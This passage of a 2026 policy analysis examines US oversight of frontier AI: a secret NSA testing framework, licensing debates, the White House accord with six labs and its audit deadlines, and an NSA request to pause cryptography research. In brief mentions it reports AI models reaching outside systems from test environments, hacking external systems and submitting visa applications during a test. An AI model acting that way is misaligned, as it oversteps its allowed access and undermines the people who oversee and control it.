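The list partly shows how the system works. The government says the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office, so labs apparently submit their customers and officials reply with the ones they approve. The 28 messages cover 12 weeks, an average of one every three days, so approving customers had evidently become routine.

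### Reasons for secrecy, and what it costs

Some of this information should stay secret. If the benchmark were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA worries about most. A public list of trusted partners would also help hackers, who might steal access from one of a lab's less careful customers if they can't get into the lab itself.

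These reasons apply less well to seven pages of procedure. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks only the framework's text, the terms of taking part, the participants' names, and the way officials choose who gets access, not the benchmark or the threshold. The government could release the criteria for choosing a partner without naming any partner. But the government says that nothing in the 60 pages can be separated out and released, and that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

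That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which described the framework as unclassified, because the national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers properly classified material. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the remark may have been careless, and a judge is likely to ask which explanation is correct.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Publishing a voluntary framework would let outsiders see when a lab ignored it, as the Seoul commitments let critics see that Google had been slow to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A compulsory framework could at least bind the companies, even if it were secret. With a framework that is both secret and voluntary, a lab could break every term, or officials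 could ask for more than the text provides, without the public finding out.

Secrecy also favours companies that already have access. Officials largely left out developers of open-source models when previewing the framework, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). A start-up can only learn whether its next model will qualify by asking the government, while its larger competitors have read the rules. Smaller companies did attend the August meeting, which weakens this criticism a little.

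Safety research may suffer as well. Protect Democracy contrasts the unpublished framework with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI and outside evaluators took about six weeks to publish detailed reports that other labs could learn from. Researchers at those labs can't tell whether the government tests for that kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or wrongly assume that it is handling the problem.

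Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with other countries. The White House's September request to hold models back from Britain's AI Security Institute would be consistent with the public order if officials regard the institute as just another trusted partner, because the order puts the US government's 30 days before trusted partners' access. The framework might settle the question, but the British public can't read it because it is unpublished.

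### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, and an official can refuse. The administration says in the order that it has not created such a system, and legally this is probably right. Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without a statute to base it on, and that the courts would have quickly blocked an attempt.

Dean Ball thinks the legal form is misleading. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he wrote that the order had set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He had said so when Trump signed it, and he thought the shutdown of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 had proved him right. Ball and Frazier had earlier called for a period in which the government could try out new models before release, so he is hard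 to dismiss as an opponent of all testing.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the left. It argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It describes the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other lab. It also warns of political abuse, with a hypothetical in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public would not know if it had, because the trusted partners' names are secret.

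The order's disclaimer offers labs little protection against such pressure. It covers only what the section on frontier models authorises, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later.

OpenAI's decision to comply in June may reflect strong pressure. It lost 13 days of general sales by complying, while Anthropic lost its models for 18 days under the controls. If lost days were all that mattered, OpenAI should have complied only if it thought refusal had at least a 72% chance (13 divided by 18) of bringing similar controls. But refusing also risked angering customers and damaging relations with the government, and on 26 June nobody knew that the controls on Anthropic would end within the week. OpenAI may also have thought the request partly reasonable, so its compliance is consistent with coercion but doesn't prove it.

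The argument for calling this licensing is strongest for early access, where officials approve customers by name, and less certain for public release. Axios' report of a "green light" suggests that OpenAI waited for permission, but that was a single launch before the framework existed. It would be a clear test if a lab released a covered model over officials' objections, but no lab is known to have tried.

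If it is licensing, it lacks the protections a licensing law would normally include, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approvals to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, but it wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Under such a law, labs would lose the formal right to refuse, but they would know what the government could demand.

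### The NSA as examiner, and what is left for CAISI

The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director sets the threshold. No outside body checks whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every lab. The agency also has its own interest in these models. It collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and it was already using Anthropic's Mythos in the spring. If a model counts as covered, the NSA may see it a month before anyone else outside the lab. The order calls for limits on how the government uses models it receives, but any detailed limits are in documents the public can't see.

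There are good reasons to involve the NSA anyway. It has expert hackers and secure networks, and it knows what foreign attackers can already do, so it can judge whether a model adds to their abilities. CAISI would struggle to match that on its small budget.

CAISI nevertheless had a claim to the job. It had signed testing agreements with five labs by May, and Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the draft order as largely an extension of that work. The signed order does not mention CAISI. The agencies designing the benchmark and the framework must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But the order does not list either official among those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

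This weakens CAISI's position with the labs. A company with limited time before a launch will give its best engineers to the agency whose opinion affects the launch. CAISI can still test models under its own agreements, and it examined Anthropic's new safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5. It also still matters for biological and chemical risks, which the benchmark doesn't cover. But for hacking, which now worries the White House most, CAISI has become an adviser to a process that other agencies run.

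The public also loses the ability to scrutinize the testing. CAISI has published numerical test results that outsiders can question, including its comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so a lab can't easily prove a good score to customers, and independent researchers can't check whether the tests measure what they should.

New legislation might not restore CAISI's role. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory review by the NSA, backed by penalties.

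## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump made the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on 29 September 2026. He posted the text on his social media site the same day, whereas officials refused to publish their testing framework. The accord fills one page and has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for AI of every kind, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use the term.

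Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, where he is president. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later White House statements list SpaceX as the signatory.

### Four layers of control

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of what the companies accepted:

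1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from getting into other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
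4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The wording about unintended access reflects the summer's events. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems from test environments, and Meta had disclosed its own incident.

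Large companies control their finances in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. One advantage is that a worried engineer's warning can reach directors without passing through the managers who want to launch the product. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But OpenAI already had a safety committee of directors at the time, with the power to halt a release, so having a committee evidently isn't enough if it doesn't hear the warnings or doesn't act on them.

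Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before. The accord is weaker in one respect than the Seoul commitments of 2024, because none of its four layers requires a company to stop work on a model that is too dangerous.

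### Who wrote it, and who didn't sign

The idea came from Zuckerberg. He had sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before, and they talked about AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and sent a draft to the other executives before their lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

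The president signed a document drafted by one of the companies being overseen. That isn't damning in itself, since somebody has to write a first draft and a company knows what it can deliver. But the company also had an interest in what the draft left out, and the final text has no penalties or dates. Outsiders could tell whether officials made the executive order on testing stricter or looser, but they can't tell here because nobody has published Zuckerberg's version.

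Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Their reasons for not signing are unclear. Both companies develop their own models and hold stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI. Microsoft doesn't object to all pledges, since it later joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in signing the ten voluntary Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

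### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It creates no legal duties, and the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" Barbry still thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

A moral promise can gain some legal force if a company lies about keeping it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, and California's case against OpenAI rests partly on a similar state law. Securities law also punishes false statements to investors, which matters to a lab selling shares to the public. A company would therefore take less legal risk by openly refusing to hire an auditor than by pretending to have one.

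The accord's last paragraph also contains a faint threat of legislation, since it allows that the four steps might eventually become law. But on the day he signed it, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes Congress as at an impasse and quotes Speaker Johnson calling consensus "elusive". If a law would cost a lab $100 million a year and the lab sees a 2% chance of it passing, the expected cost is $2 million a year. Avoiding that might justify spending on a modest audit, but it wouldn't persuade a lab to delay a valuable product.

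Fear of the president is probably a stronger motive. In June his officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to fix or withdraw its best models, and an executive who ignored a document Trump had signed could expect some kind of trouble. But this fear has little to do with the accord's terms, because officials could overlook a broken promise by a company they liked or punish a company that had kept all of its promises.

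### Comparison with a treaty

Trump said he had signed the accord "as president", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. His signature appears beside those of six chief executives and founders, which makes the page resemble a treaty between heads of state. The table compares the accord with an actual treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

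| | INF Treaty | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and the Soviet Union | Six companies and the president |
| Duties | Both sides destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The companies set up four layers of control |
| Verification | Each side's inspectors visit the other's sites | Each company hires an auditor |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice, with reasons | No procedure |
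| Disputes | A joint commission | No procedure |

The accord imposes duties only on the companies. A state can respond to a breach of a treaty by suspending its own obligations, but the US government promised nothing in the accord that it could withhold. The companies presumably hope for lighter regulation in return, though the text doesn't mention it.

Without a withdrawal clause, a company could let its auditor's contract lapse without telling anyone. The INF Treaty also failed eventually, but other governments had years to prepare because the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August.

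The accord has no procedure for disputes, which would matter as soon as anyone disagreed about its wording. For example, a company might count a director as independent even though the director had invested in its main supplier. Nobody has the authority under the accord to decide whether that is acceptable.

Supporters can reply that the INF negotiations took about six years, while the accord took about a week. A short text without inspectors was probably all that six competing companies could agree on in that time. The missing parts could be added later, and in December the administration added one, a timetable.

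### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, but did not say what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Scott Kupor, formerly of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had handled the dispute with Anthropic. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), one of the force's purposes was to limit regulation. Trump said it would also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, none of which had signed the accord (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*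 (2026)).

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman. Before the task force's first official meeting, its leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". It is unclear what they could do to a company that ignored the warning, since no federal law requires labs to report such incidents to them.

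According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. The White House says participants in the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

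On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. The first two columns of the table follow Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
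| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

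These dates improve on the September text, which had none. The task force obtained them in 65 days, without any formal power over the companies. The government now has something definite to ask about in January.

The steps are in an awkward order. The auditors arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. If they help write those standards, they will later be judging their own work. The board committees may meet on the day the standards are due, when they would have paperwork to review but no record of how the controls had performed. The companies promised only to "aim" for that meeting, so a company that never holds it could still claim to have kept its word. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

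### Who chooses the auditor and reads the report

Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to "hire an external auditor". The company therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence about this problem. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely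 to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they visited reduced their pollution.

The task force could copy part of this by collecting a fee from the six companies and assigning auditors from an approved list, which would take no new law if the companies agreed. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second auditor would need the same access to the lab and there is no agreed unit of model safety.

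The published terms don't settle what the auditor may see. To judge whether a lab's controls work, an auditor would need to examine unreleased models, read records of failed tests, and speak privately with staff. An auditor who saw only written policies could accurately report that they were excellent without knowing whether the controls work.

The auditor reports to the board committee. The accord doesn't require the company to show the report to the government or the public, so a serious finding could stay among a few directors. Their independence is also limited. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace any director who displeases him. The accord borrows the structure of financial auditing, which has legal supports that the accord lacks. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed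 company's financial auditor and set up a separate board to inspect the auditors. Investors can also read the auditor's opinion.

A company that misses a deadline faces no automatic consequence, but the task force could at least embarrass it. The task force's own 120 days run from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, to 12 February, twelve days after the companies' last deadline. It could therefore list which companies had met each deadline, and recommend legislation if several had not.

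### A finished job or a start

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, defended the accord as a success. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and called the lunch "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence". The comparison does not favor the accord, because the 1944 conference produced the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, both with binding charters.

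Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that frontier models are "very complex" and hard for an outsider to get into. Vice President JD Vance also prefers working with the companies to regulating them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

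Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the harm. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for a stronger measure, mandatory testing of the most advanced models, but the United States, Britain and France did not join them.

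On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed following up with a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier labs, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block a dangerous training run. After building a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

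Sacks called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). People who make this charge usually argue that large companies can afford rules that small ones can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earned $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. The rules would then protect established labs from competition, and voters would give those labs credit for the rules.

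Critics can argue that the industry has captured oversight by limiting the government's role to signing the accord. Meta's chief executive drafted it, the companies will write their own minimum standards and hire their own examiners, and nobody at the lunch represented the people a failure would harm.

So far the charge of regulatory capture fits the accord better than it fits Amodei's proposal. An agency captured by a company seldom has the power to stop that company's main project, but Amodei would let officials block Anthropic's own training runs. The waiting period would also hurt the leading lab most. Sacks still has a point about the details, because the leader may keep its lead if every lab has to wait, and a badly chosen threshold could subject start-ups to the rules. California's SB 53 avoids the second problem by reserving its strictest rules for large developers.

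Amodei's offer also carried little risk. With Congress deadlocked and Trump opposed to new rules, a lab can ask for strict regulation without expecting to face it soon. How the lab lobbies if a bill starts to advance will be a better test of its sincerity.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The labs had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

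The companies answered on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, but this doesn't prove that they refused, since a lab can stop a project without telling anyone. In September, by contrast, Anthropic had apparently complied when the White House asked it to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

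The government's public position makes the request harder to interpret. At their meeting on 3 December, the task force and the companies repeated the official assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA might agree and still want a pause, because a small weakness can lead researchers to a larger one. Besides protecting American codes, the agency breaks foreign ones, so a flaw is more useful to it while few people know about it.

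The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs, and that if American labs stop while others carry on, the people who must replace the weak codes will get less warning.

The accord did not help with any of this because it has no procedure for urgent requests, no rule about which agency may make them, and no independent body to decide whether a pause is justified. Two months after signing a public agreement, the government and the labs handled one of their most sensitive problems through a private request, which the public learned about from a newspaper.

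### A lawsuit over bargaining as a group

Unlike countries that agree to slow down an arms race, companies that agree to slow down a product may be breaking American antitrust law, which bans competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. On 18 September, eleven days before the accord, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on this basis, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had called for slower development that month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had supported the call. The subscribers claim that this amounted to an illegal agreement.

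They will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court also held in 1961 that competitors may campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. The labs would face more legal risk if each had privately promised to delay a model provided that the others did too.

The accord comes closer to this line than a speech does, because it commits six companies, several of them direct competitors, to meet regularly about standards. A shared rule that each company must hire an auditor probably doesn't cross it, since the rule doesn't reduce what anyone sells. It would be much riskier for the companies to agree not to release any model until the group is satisfied, although that might do more for safety.

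Trump's signature would not necessarily protect the labs from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol together to support its price, and rejected their defence that government officials had tacitly approved. Ferguson's agency enforces antitrust law, and he could decide not to pursue the labs over meetings that his task force encourages. But he can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

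Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. With guidance, the labs would know which subjects regulators would let them discuss, though a court might still disagree.

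A statute would avoid most of the problem. If the law required a 60-day wait, labs could comply without making an agreement with one another, and the requirement would also bind Microsoft, Amazon and any other company that had declined to sign. Until such a law exists, the risk of a lawsuit limits what the labs can offer the government as a group. It also gives labs that don't want to slow down a respectable reason to stay out of the discussion.
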